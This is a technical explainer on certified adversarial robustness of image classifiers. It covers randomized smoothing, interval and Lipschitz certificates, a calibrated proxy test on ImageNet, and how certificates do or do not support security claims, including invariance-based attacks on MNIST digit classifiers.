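# From Pointwise Robustness Certificates to System-Level Security Claims

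## What a robustness certificate states and what a security claim adds

A robustness certificate is a proof about a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It proves that the classifier gives the same answer for every change of bounded size to one particular input, or to a bounded number of its training samples. Researchers developed certificates in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but that a classifier gets wrong. In the best-known case, faint noise added to a photograph of a panda makes an image classifier answer "gibbon". *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) pairs this case with a stop sign with a few stickers, which people still read easily but deep-learning models can misread.

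A security claim is broader than a robustness certificate. It is a claim that an attacker with stated goals, knowledge, permitted actions and number of attempts (together, the threat model) cannot make a deployed system fail more than a stated amount. A certificate can support such a claim only alongside premises about labels, attackers, training data and software, none of which a proof about the classifier establishes.

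### What the proof covers

"Slightly" needs a number. The usual choice is an lp norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change across all the pixels at once. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: square the change to each pixel value, add the squares, take the root. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. All inputs within distance r of an input x form a norm ball around x, and the certificate is a statement about that ball:

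for all x′ within r of x, f(x′) = f(x)

Here f is the classifier and r is the certified radius. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate that, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an l2 radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by the full 255 grey levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

The older kind of evidence for robustness was a failed attack, which is weak evidence because a better attack may later succeed. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes a decade in which new attacks repeatedly broke defences. A certificate guarantees that no attack, known or unknown, can change the model's answer inside the certified ball.

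A certification method is sound if it never certifies a ball in which the answer changes. It is complete if it also certifies every ball in which the answer is constant. Complete certification of neural networks is NP-complete, so it is unlikely to be feasible for large ones, and nearly all practical methods are sound but incomplete. When such a method fails to certify a ball, the ball may still contain no adversarial example.

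Interval bound propagation proves the statement by passing the whole ball through the network at once. Each pixel enters as an interval, say 0.5 ± 0.1, instead of a number. A linear layer maps the centres of the intervals as it would any input and multiplies their half-widths by the absolute values of its weights; *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the formulas. For example, a neuron that computes 2a − b from a = 0.5 ± 0.1 and b = 0.3 ± 0.1 has centre 0.7 and half-width 0.3, so its value lies between 0.4 and 1.0. An activation function that never decreases, such as the ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), acts on the two endpoints. The proof is complete if, at the last layer, the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. The method discards all relations between neurons, so the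 intervals tend to widen from layer to layer. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks it as the fastest and loosest of the main bound-propagation methods. It became useful because Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that bounds that are weak on ordinary networks become tight when training takes them into account.

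Lipschitz bounds use a single number for the whole network, the Lipschitz constant L. If the input shifts by a distance d, the class scores shift by at most L times d. For the l2 norm, *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the certified radius as the margin, which is the gap between the top score and the runner-up, divided by √2·L. A network with L = 1 and a margin of 0.7 therefore has a certified radius of about 0.5. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives L. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector, and a ReLU's is 1. In a network with ordinary training, the product is far too large and the radius far too small to use, so designers build layers with a constant of 1 and train the network for wide margins. Each certificate then takes one run of the network, since L is the same for every input.

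### Randomized smoothing

Interval and Lipschitz methods both depend on the network's internal structure. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, which is why it was the first method to reach full-size photographs. Take any classifier f. To classify x, add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel, run f, repeat many times with fresh noise, and answer with the class that collects the most votes. The smoothed classifier g is the ideal version of this vote, with infinitely many voters:

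g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, where ε is Gaussian noise N(0, σ²I)

The certificate applies to g. The base classifier f may be as brittle as before.

Suppose that under the noise f returns the top class with probability at least p, and any other class with probability at most q. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then gives the same answer everywhere within the l2 radius

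R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations: Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) is 1.96. In practice people assume the worst about the remaining votes, that a single rival gets them all. Then q = 1 − p and the formula shrinks to R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The argument behind the formula is short. Move the input by some change δ, and the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The old and new clouds overlap. All that anyone knows about f is that it answers "A" on a share p of the old cloud, so the question is how small A's share of the new cloud could be. An unfavourable f would give its A answers in the places that are common in the old cloud and rare in the new one, which are the places on the far side from δ. Cohen and colleagues use an argument like the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about telling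 two distributions apart, to show that the worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. That boundary stands Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations ahead of x. After the move it stands only Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations ahead, where ‖δ‖ is the l2 length of the change, and A's share of the vote has dropped to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This share stays above one half, so the class wins, exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Real networks need not have flat boundaries, so g may well be robust to larger changes than the formula guarantees. But the vote shares alone cannot justify a larger radius, because for any change longer than R, some base classifier has the same shares and a smoothed answer that flips.

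Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certifying program estimates it. It first runs f on a small batch of noisy copies (100 in the original experiments) to guess the top class. Then it draws a much larger fresh batch and counts how many copies f assigns to that class. Reusing the first batch would bias the count upward, because the class was chosen for being the most common in that batch. From the count the program computes a lower confidence bound on p, normally by the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard and slightly cautious way to bound a proportion. If the bound exceeds one half, the program returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains.

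The failure probability, alpha, is the allowed chance that the bound exceeds the true p and the radius is too large. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, gives alpha = 0.001 with 100,000 samples as standard practice. He also notes that the 99.9 percent confidence level describes the procedure before it runs and doesn't guarantee any one estimate afterward. Alpha applies to a single run, so a service that answers millions of queries has to account for the chance of failure across all of them.

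With σ = 0.5, alpha = 0.001 and 100,000 samples, the numbers come out as follows.

| Votes for the top class | Lower bound on p | Φ⁻¹ of the bound | Certified l2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81 | 1.9 |
| 99,000 | 0.9890 | 2.29 | 1.14 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| 50,000 | 0.495 | below zero | none (abstains) |

The top row gives the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 samples. A unanimous vote cannot establish that p equals 1; it only rules out values of p for which unanimity would have a chance below one in a thousand. Setting p to the power 100,000 equal to 0.001 gives p = 0.99993, and so a radius of 3.81σ. A classifier that returned the same class for every input would get no larger a certified radius, although its true radius is infinite. Ten times as many samples would raise the maximum only to about 2.2. Near the maximum, the radius is also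 very sensitive to dissent. One vote in a hundred for another class reduces the radius by 40 percent.

### In the laboratory and at run time

Developers use certificates in two ways, and the guarantees differ. In the laboratory they run the certifier over a test set of unaltered inputs with known labels and report the certified accuracy at a radius r: the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that also have a certified radius of at least r. Mangal and colleagues prove what this number is worth. Assume that the true label, the one competent human judges would give, never changes within r of a natural input, and that natural inputs with different labels lie at least 2r apart. Then certified accuracy over a population of inputs is a floor under the model's accuracy against any attacker who takes inputs as they come from that population and moves each by at most r. (A test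 set only estimates the population figure, with a sampling error of its own.)

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, stress that this floor holds only if the inputs in use follow the same distribution as the test data, which is hard to ensure when some users are attackers. Reliability engineers call the distribution of inputs that a system receives in use its operational profile.

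At run time, however, the system receives an input that someone may already have altered. It has neither the original nor a label, so it cannot compute a certificate for the ball around the original. Instead, it certifies the input it received and checks that the certified radius is at least r, the largest change an attacker is expected to make. This works because distance is symmetric. If the attacker moved the original by at most r, then the original lies within r of the received input, inside the certified ball, and the classifier gives both the same class. Mangal and colleagues prove this.

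When an attacker's changes are not symmetric, a run-time certificate has to cover the changes that would reverse them. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, call the set it must cover the inverse ball. For example, if an attacker inserts words into a text, deleting those words recovers the original, so the certificate has to cover deletions. A certificate that covered only insertions would be true but would not cover the original text.

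If the check fails, the system abstains and a fallback, perhaps a human reviewer, takes over. An attacker can try to force an abstention. Suppose a photograph has a smoothed radius of 0.8 and the attacker may move it by 0.5. The smoothed answer will not change, but the radius can shrink by as much as the distance moved, so the altered photograph may have a radius of only 0.3 and fail a run-time check at 0.5. To guarantee that the system still answers, the original would need a radius of 1.0, twice the attacker's budget. Certified accuracy at 0.5 measured in the laboratory therefore overstates how often a system with a run-time check will answer under attack. Lorenz and colleagues attacked certification with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that a model learns in training. By poisoning 1 percent of the training data, they cut the share of certifiable predictions by up to 95 percentage points.

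Run-time checks also have to be fast. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which is acceptable in a laboratory but far too slow for most services. Lipschitz networks are much better suited to run-time checks. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) built the margin test into the network itself as an extra output class meaning "not certified".

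Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the smoothing certificate with a test that needs less computation, calibrated on sample data. On ImageNet, at the small radius of 0.14, their test approved 56 percent of images, compared with 70 percent for full smoothing, and the certification step took one run of the model instead of 1,950. The test provides a marginal guarantee rather than a proof for each input. This guarantee bounds the average rate of false approvals over inputs drawn from a distribution, here with a tolerance of 5 percent. That may be a good tradeoff for a stream of ordinary customers, but it is a much worse one against an attacker who chooses which inputs to send.

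### The premises of a security claim

A marketplace might use a smoothed classifier to block photographs of firearms. A security claim for this filter might be that an attacker who knows the model, can alter each firearm photograph by at most 0.5 in l2 distance and has ten attempts per photograph will get fewer than 5% of these photographs past the filter. Engineers defend such claims with an assurance case, a structured argument that supports the main claim with smaller claims and each smaller claim with evidence. A certificate is evidence for one of the smaller claims, that alterations of up to 0.5 do not change the filter's answer, and the others need separate evidence.

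The filter has to be right about the unaltered photograph. Brau and colleagues state plainly that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, but not whether it is correct. Wong and Kolter (2017) made the same reservation when they introduced one of the early methods in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that an image an attacker has already pushed into the wrong class can have its own certificate. They also point out that a classifier that gave one class 75 percent of the votes on every input would certify all of them, even though its predictions would be uninformative. They conclude that a certificate does not show whether an input has been attacked.

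That seems to contradict Mangal and colleagues' theorem that an input which passes the run-time check is not an adversarial example, but only because the two groups make different assumptions. Mangal and colleagues assume that the attacker moved the input by no more than r, and they count an input as adversarial only if its class differs from the original's. Cullen and colleagues do not assume this limit in general, and they ask whether the prediction is correct. They accept that the prediction stays constant where the limit holds. So if the filter certifies a photograph of a pistol as a kitchen tool, either the filter also misclassifies the original or the attacker moved the input by more than 0.5, and the operator cannot tell from the certificate which is the case.

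The radius has to fit the task. If it is too large, the ball includes images that people would label differently, so a classifier that gives the same answer across the ball must get some of them wrong. If it is too small, an attacker can make invisible changes that fall outside the ball. Cullen and colleagues think many current certificates have radii this small.

The mathematics also does not confine the attacker to the ball. Rotating a photograph of a pistol or putting a sticker on it can change the image enormously in l2 distance and still leave the pistol recognisable. The choice of norm matters too. If every pixel value changes by the same amount, an l2 ball of radius r covers the change only up to r divided by the square root of the number of values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so the best radius in the table above, 1.9, covers a shift of the whole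 image by little more than one grey level in 255. Mangal and colleagues defend lp balls as a minimal requirement, because a model that fails under imperceptible noise is not fit for any security work. That is a fair defence of the research, but meeting a minimal requirement does not limit what an attacker can do by other means.

Certified accuracy is an average over a population of inputs, so the security claim also requires that the attacker's starting input, before any alteration, be drawn at random from that population. If 20 percent of firearm photographs have no certificate at radius 0.5, an attacker who can choose the photograph will look for one of those. For the same reason, the system has to enforce a limit on the number of attempts. Cullen and colleagues add that a service which reveals its certified radii makes adversarial examples easier to find, because the attacker can skip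 the region that each radius rules out. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access.

A certificate for an input applies to a fixed, trained classifier, so it remains valid even if someone shaped that classifier by tampering with the training data. Other certificates address such tampering by fixing a poisoning budget, the number of training samples that an attacker may add, remove or alter without changing a certified prediction. A security claim based on one of these certificates needs the premise that the tampering stayed within the budget.

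Last, the deployed program must match the one in the proof, with the same weights, noise level and image preprocessing, and its arithmetic must preserve the theorem's guarantee. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) distinguishes the ideal radius from the one an implementation computes, which may be unsound. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) demonstrates that earlier certifiers for Lipschitz-type networks were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit, partly because a common shortcut for estimating how much a layer can stretch its input does not guarantee an upper bound.

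## A certified ImageNet classifier: from single images to a percentage

In the ImageNet test, a classifier sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. In November 2026 Zargarbashi and colleagues reported that a smoothed ImageNet classifier certifies 70.06 percent of test images at an l2 radius of 0.14 and has a certified accuracy of 56.08 percent. They used these figures as a benchmark for their own test, which takes less computation. The figures are also a good example of how researchers get from a proof about one photograph to a percentage.

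### One photograph

The classifier is a ResNet-50, a mid-sized image network, trained on noisy photographs (σ = 0.5). It classifies 2,000 noisy copies of each test photograph, using 50 to choose the class and 1,950 to count that class's votes. If the class gets 1,500 votes, its true vote share is at least 0.738 at 99.9 percent confidence, and the certified radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.738), or 0.32. This exceeds the required radius of 0.14, for which a lower bound of 0.61 on the vote share, or about 1,260 votes, is enough.

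A radius of 0.14 is small. An attacker would use all of it by changing one colour value of one pixel by 36 levels out of 255.

### From photographs to a percentage

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested 2,048 photographs. The classifier gave 56.08 percent of them the right class with a certificate, and 13.98 percent a wrong class with a certificate. The remaining 29.94 percent got no certificate at 0.14. One certificate in five therefore guarantees a wrong answer, and a service that showed only certified answers would be wrong that often even without an attack.

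Certified accuracy estimates a probability: the chance that a new photograph from the same source as the test set gets both the right class and a certificate. As in an opinion poll, the margin of error depends on the sample size n. For a measured share p, the 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 56 percent measured on 500 photographs, a common size for these tests, the margin of sampling error is 4.4 points either way. With 2,048 photographs it is 2.1 points, and with 50,000 it would be 0.4. Samples are small because certification takes so much computing time. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs with up to 100,000 noisy copies each takes over 1,500 hours on a GPU, the kind of processor that runs neural networks. The failure probability of the certificates matters much less than sampling error. At 0.1 percent per photograph, we would expect at most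 about two false certificates among the 2,048.

### Larger radii

The best results of 2025 and 2026 at larger radii mostly come from classifiers with a diffusion model in front. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise, so it can also clean up each noisy copy before it reaches the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, noticed that the cleaned-up copies differ from real photographs in ways that degrade the classifier's predictions. They searched for the noise that degraded predictions most and trained the classifier on the resulting images. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured an earlier model of this kind without the extra training.

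| l2 radius | Noise level σ | Certified accuracy, Hedayatnia and colleagues | Certified accuracy, earlier model measured by Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 74% | 64.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 64% | 52.4% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 56% | 34.8% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 40% | 24.0% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 29% | not reported |

Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet photographs, so their figures have margins of error of 9 or 10 points either way. At radius 0.5, their model scored 74 percent and the best earlier model in their comparison scored 68 percent, a difference of six photographs.

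No single classifier achieves a whole column of the table, because an operator has to pick one noise level. With 10,000 noisy copies and σ = 0.5, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 1.6, so the figures for radii of 2.0 and above need stronger noise. Stronger noise lowers accuracy at small radii. When σ goes from 0.5 to 1.0, the model that Sun and colleagues measured drops from 64.4 to 47.8 percent at radius 0.5.

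Sun and colleagues tried to avoid this choice with a second network that picks the noise level for each photograph. They proved that the certificate remains valid if the chosen level is constant throughout the certified ball, and they use another round of smoothing to certify that it is constant. On ImageNet their method reached 60.6 percent at 0.5 and 48.0 percent at 1.0, still below the fixed-noise model.

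Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* that their method raises certified accuracy at large radii by up to 182.6 percent relative to earlier smoothing methods. They vary the noise from pixel to pixel, so the certified region is an ellipsoid instead of a ball. The size of the largest l2 ball inside it depends on the pixel with the weakest noise. They measure both this ball and the whole region, but only the figures for the ball are comparable with the table.

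*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports certified accuracy of 58.2 percent at radius 0.5 and 46.5 percent at radius 1.0, with less than a tenth of the usual computing time. In the same comparison, the method of Hong and colleagues reached 58.9 and 50.1 percent. The new method replaces vote counting with a formula that approximates how noise spreads through the network, then draws samples from that approximation. Its figures are doubtful because its confidence bound covers the sampling error but not the approximation error. The paper's own comparison on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, suggests that the approximation error is large. For networks trained without noise, counting real votes gave a certified accuracy of 0.8 percent at radius 0.5, while the formula gave 81.1 percent. A count of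 100,000 votes is very accurate, so the formula probably overstates the vote shares.

### Photographs outside the test set

A certified accuracy of 56 percent estimates how often certification will succeed on new photographs like those in the test. It doesn't certify any particular future photograph. To learn whether the answer is constant around a new photograph, a service has to run the classifier on noisy copies of it.

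Suppose certified accuracy were 80 percent for animals and 32 percent for tools. A test set with equal numbers of each would give 56 percent, but a hardware shop whose uploads are 90 percent tools would get 37 percent from the same classifier. If the shop knew its operational profile, it could reweight the two figures, but an attacker who picks the starting photograph could send only tools. The ImageNet test has 2,048 photographs in 1,000 classes, or about two per class, which is too few to reveal such differences.

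A change in the mix of inputs does not make any certificate false. If the service certifies each upload, it will abstain more often on the difficult ones.

### The proxy certificate

To avoid most of the 2,000 runs per upload, Zargarbashi and colleagues run the full certificate only on a small calibration set and judge later inputs with a proxy, a faster test that stands in for the certificate. The proxy adds noise to the input once, runs the network and approves the answer if the network's score for the class exceeds a threshold λ, which is the hard part to choose.

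1. Collect n clean photographs without labels (200 to 500 in the experiments). They must be exchangeable with the clean photographs that the service will receive, meaning that if someone shuffled old and new together, every order would be equally likely. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. Photographs from the network's own training set do not.
2. Run the full certificate on each photograph. A certified photograph can't lead to a false approval, because no attack within the radius changes its class. Only the uncertified ones are a risk.
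3. Add noise to each photograph once and record the network's score.
4. Let k be the number of uncertified photographs that the proxy would approve at a given λ. Choose the lowest λ for which (1 + k)/(n + 1) is at most a limit β.

This rule is an instance of conformal risk control, a general method for setting a threshold that keeps an average error rate below a chosen level. The extra 1 in the formula counts the next, unseen photograph as a failure. Because the photographs are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to hold any place among the n + 1, so its average risk is at most β.

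The limit β has to be stricter than the error rate α that the operator will tolerate, because the calibration photographs are clean and future ones may not be. An attacker who moves an input by r can raise the chance that its noisy copy wins approval. The mathematics of smoothing limits the rise, and working backward from α gives

β = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ)

With α = 5 percent, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, β is 2.7 percent. In a calibration set of 500, the proxy may then approve at most 12 uncertified photographs. In return, the operator gets the following guarantee for any attack within the radius:

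P(the attack changes the class and the proxy approves) ≤ α

The service still needs a vote over 50 noisy copies to choose the class, so the total is 51 runs instead of 2,000. When the proxy rejects an input, the service can abstain or fall back on the full certificate. The ImageNet results are below.

| l2 radius | Full certificate: certified / certified and correct | Proxy alone: approved / approved and correct | Average runs per photograph, proxy with fallback |
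|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% / 56.1% | 56.1% / 48.5% | 829 |
| 0.25 | 64.9% / 53.6% | 46.3% / 41.7% | 1,042 |
| 0.50 | 54.7% / 47.6% | 29.0% / 28.0% | 1,512 |
| 0.75 | 45.5% / 41.1% | none | not reported |

The two 56.1 percent figures in the top row match by coincidence. The proxy performs well at tiny radii but worsens quickly as the radius grows. At radius 0.75, the limit β is below 0.1 percent, and a calibration set of 500 photographs is too small to establish a rate that low, even with no bad approvals. The set would need about 1,200 photographs before the proxy could approve anything.

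With fallback at radius 0.14, the system approves 72.35 percent of photographs, slightly more than the full certificate does. The proxy accepts the additional 2.29 percent, which the full certificate rejects. Some of these photographs may well be robust, but nobody has proved it.

### A million attacked photographs

If an attacker alters a million photographs by up to 0.14 each, a 5 percent bound allows for 50,000 cases in which the attack changes the class and the proxy approves the result. If the proxy still approves 56 percent of the photographs, one approval in eleven could be false. Zargarbashi and colleagues add that errors in the full certificate during calibration could raise the bound to 5.1 percent. Full smoothing with a failure probability of 0.1 percent allows for 1,000 false certificates in a million, whichever photographs the attacker sends.

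The real number may be far below 50,000. When the researchers attacked CIFAR-10 images with a method designed to break smoothed classifiers, the proxy falsely approved 0.69 percent at radius 0.12, or about 7,000 in a million. But a better attack might raise that rate, so a security claim has to use the bound. An operator can lower α, but the proxy then approves fewer images. On CIFAR-10 at the same radius, lowering α from 5 to 2 percent cut the share of approved images from 47 to 30 percent.

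Most inputs to most services are clean, and Zargarbashi and colleagues use this in their argument. If one upload in a thousand comes from an attacker, the bound allows 50 false approvals per million uploads instead of 50,000. The lower figure depends on attackers sending no more than that share of uploads and on the photographs they start from resembling everyone else's.

### What the 5 percent averages over

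The bound is an average over calibration sets as well as photographs, but an operator usually has only one calibration set. To see how much this matters, Zargarbashi and colleagues drew 500 sets of 500 images from CIFAR-10. At radius 0.12, the limit β on the proxy's rate of approving uncertified images is 2.97 percent. The actual rate averaged 2.80 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.76 percentage points. If the rates are roughly normally distributed, about two in five sets exceed the limit. A set one standard deviation above the average has a rate of 3.56 percent, and smoothing then guarantees only that the rate under attack is at most 5.9 percent. Using sets of 5,000 images reduced the standard deviation to 0.34 percentage points, so an operator can largely fix this problem with more data.

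The guarantee also doesn't extend to individual classes or subgroups. In the CIFAR-10 test, the rate was 3.46 percent for trucks and 2.08 percent for dogs. Among the images the proxy approved, the full certificate had rejected 12 percent of the cats and deer but only 4 percent of the ships. On ImageNet at radius 0.12, the rate was zero in the best hundred classes and 4.3 percent in the worst hundred, though some of that gap must be luck because there were so few images per class. A separate threshold for each class would help, but at radius 0.14 each class would need at least 36 calibration photographs before the proxy could approve anything in it. ImageNet would therefore need at least 36,000 photographs, each with a full certificate run.

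Distribution shift, a difference between the calibration data and the clean inputs in use, is the most serious of the limits. In the ImageNet test, 30 percent of photographs had no certificate at 0.14, and the proxy approved about one in thirteen of those. If uploads changed so that 60 percent had no certificate, and the proxy still approved one in thirteen of them, its false-approval rate on clean photographs would double to 4.6 percent and the bound under attack would rise to about 8 percent. Nothing in the proxy's output would alert the operator. With the full certificate, the same shift would lead to more abstentions instead of more false approvals.

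Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest recalibrating on a few recent inputs, which takes little work because the inputs need no labels. However, the inputs used for calibration have to be clean, and the operators of a service under attack can't easily tell which recent inputs are.

### The cost of certifying everything

The argument for accepting these drawbacks is that the full certificate needs many more GPUs. At the rate reported in *RRISE*, a service that certified a million photographs a day with 100,000 noisy copies each would need about 1,250 GPUs running around the clock. With 2,000 copies it would need 25, and with the proxy less than one. For a ResNet-50, the proxy therefore saves about two dozen GPUs, which a bank could afford but a small website could not. The saving grows with the size of the model. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 10,000 copies per photograph for the full certificate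 in their tests with a diffusion model and a large transformer.

They sensibly recommend the proxy where a bounded error rate is tolerable, such as in auditing large datasets, monitoring, or deciding which inputs should get the full certificate.

Lipschitz networks can also certify an input with one run, and they need no sampling or calibration set. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built such networks with one to two billion parameters. Their certified accuracy at radius 0.14 is 41.2 percent, against 48.5 percent for the proxy on a ResNet-50. An operator who can train a new network can therefore have a proof for every approved photograph by giving up about seven points of accuracy. The proxy makes more sense for someone who has to keep an existing network, because it works with any classifier without retraining.

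## A digit classifier certified beyond the point where labels change

Certified radii on ImageNet are small, so researchers seldom ask whether the true label could change inside the ball. The radii are much larger on MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues published an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87 percent at an l-infinity radius of 0.4. Pixel values range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so an attacker can change every pixel by up to 102 of the 255 grey levels.

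Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered test digits by no more than 0.4 and asked people to read them. The certified model agreed with people on about 60 percent of the images altered by a program (60 in the paper's introduction, 63 in its results section). On images that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12 percent, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof was correct that the model's answer stayed the same throughout the ball, but people's answers changed because the ball around one digit contained readable images of other digits.

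### Sensitivity and invariance

Write O(x) for the label that people would give x. Start from an input x that the classifier f gets right. The usual kind of adversarial example, which Tramèr and colleagues call sensitivity-based, is an input x′ within r of x for which

f(x′) ≠ f(x), on the assumption that O(x′) = O(x)

An invariance-based adversarial example is an input x′ within r of x for which

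f(x′) = f(x), although O(x′) is a different class from O(x)

The classifier reacts to an unimportant change in the first case and ignores an important one in the second. People must be able to read the altered image as another class, so smearing a digit into a blur doesn't count. The altered image must also stay within the distance limit. Otherwise, an attacker could submit any natural digit that the model misreads as an 8 and call it an altered 8.

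A certificate rules out the first kind of failure inside the ball, but if the ball also contains an image of another class, the certificate guarantees the second kind. The attacker then doesn't need to query the model or know its weights, because the certificate already establishes the model's output. If someone can start from a photo of a hairdryer that a marketplace's firearm filter certifies as harmless and alter it within the certified radius until people see a pistol, the filter is certain to let the altered photo through.

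*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same work, gives a small example in which one classifier fails in both ways. The inputs are points in 500 dimensions, with one class on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre. The classifier measures each point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, and it is nearly always right on ordinary test data. An attacker can slide a point along the outer sphere until more of its length lies in the ignored coordinates. The true class stays the same, but the measured distance shrinks and the classifier's answer flips. The attacker can also take a point on the inner sphere and lengthen only the ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere, which changes the true class but not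 the classifier's answer. If only the usual kind of attack were tested, the classifier would look perfectly robust on the inner sphere.

The same paper describes how this can happen on MNIST. An easy way to gain l-infinity robustness is to turn every pixel fully black or fully white, with a threshold at 0.5, before classifying the image. Most alterations do not cross the threshold, so they have no effect. But suppose someone adds the strokes that turn a 1 into a 4 in a grey of 0.4. People read the image as a 4, but thresholding erases the added strokes, so the network receives exactly the original 1.

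### How people came to relabel the digits

The automatic attack alters each test digit without using a classifier. The program takes training images of other digits and rotates them by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 pixels, shears them by up to 20 percent and resizes them by up to 50 percent, none of which should change what people read. It picks the variant closest to the test digit and moves the test digit's pixels toward it, each by at most the allowed amount. The researchers chose which digits to pair, and always steered a 1 toward a 7 or a 4, for example, because those pairs gave more convincing images.

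Another version of the attack limits the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change. It groups the pixels that differ between the two images into clusters and changes only some of the clusters, since a few strokes are usually enough to make the new digit. Successful attacks changed a median of 25 of the 784 pixels.

Tramèr and colleagues ran the program on 100 random test digits. One of them also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least 70 percent of the labellers chose the same new digit. All the labellers agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90 percent agreed on the other two.

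| l-infinity limit | Relabelled, altered by program | Relabelled, altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The attack success rate was 55 percent when the number of changed pixels was limited. All these rates are lower bounds on the share of digits an attacker could turn into another digit, because a better program or a more patient editor might succeed where these failed. The 70 percent rule also counts an image that split the labellers as a failed attack.

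Reduced contrast probably explains much of the jump from 26 to 88 percent. At a limit of 0.3, a white stroke can fade only to 0.7 and a new stroke on black can reach only 0.3, so the old stroke stays brighter by at least 0.4. At a limit of 0.4, the difference can shrink to 0.2. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey image. A classifier gives that image only one label, so it can be certified only on digits of that class, and its certified accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11 percent.

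On the program's 100 images at 0.4, the certified model gave the original test label 96 times. A benchmark that assumes labels never change would have scored it at 96 percent, against 63 percent by the labels people gave. The samples are small, so sampling error alone is about 9 points either way for both the 63 percent and the 12 percent. But the handmade images came from test digits chosen at random, rather than for being easy to alter, so the true label can change within 0.4 for most of MNIST. Mangal and colleagues' theorem that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack assumes that true labels never change, so the model's certified accuracy of 87 percent is not a lower bound at this radius.

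### More robust models agreed with people less

Excessive invariance also occurs in models without certificates. Tramèr and colleagues used the images that people had relabelled to test models with only experimental evidence of robustness.

| Model | Accuracy under the usual attack at 0.3 | Agreement with people on relabelled images at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 33% |
| Binary-ABS, which uses black-and-white inputs | 77% | 0% |
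| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% |

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images with their original labels. The last column covers few images, but the pattern held when the researchers trained a series of networks at radii from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained at larger radii agreed with people less often, and even those trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one. This is not a reason to prefer the undefended network, since the usual attack breaks it completely.

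A model can be this wrong and still classify nearly every ordinary test digit correctly. The paper's explanation is that MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so some features predict the label within the collection but not in handwriting generally. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and changes of 0.4 per pixel do not alter that number. A model that relies on such features passes both the accuracy test and the robustness test.

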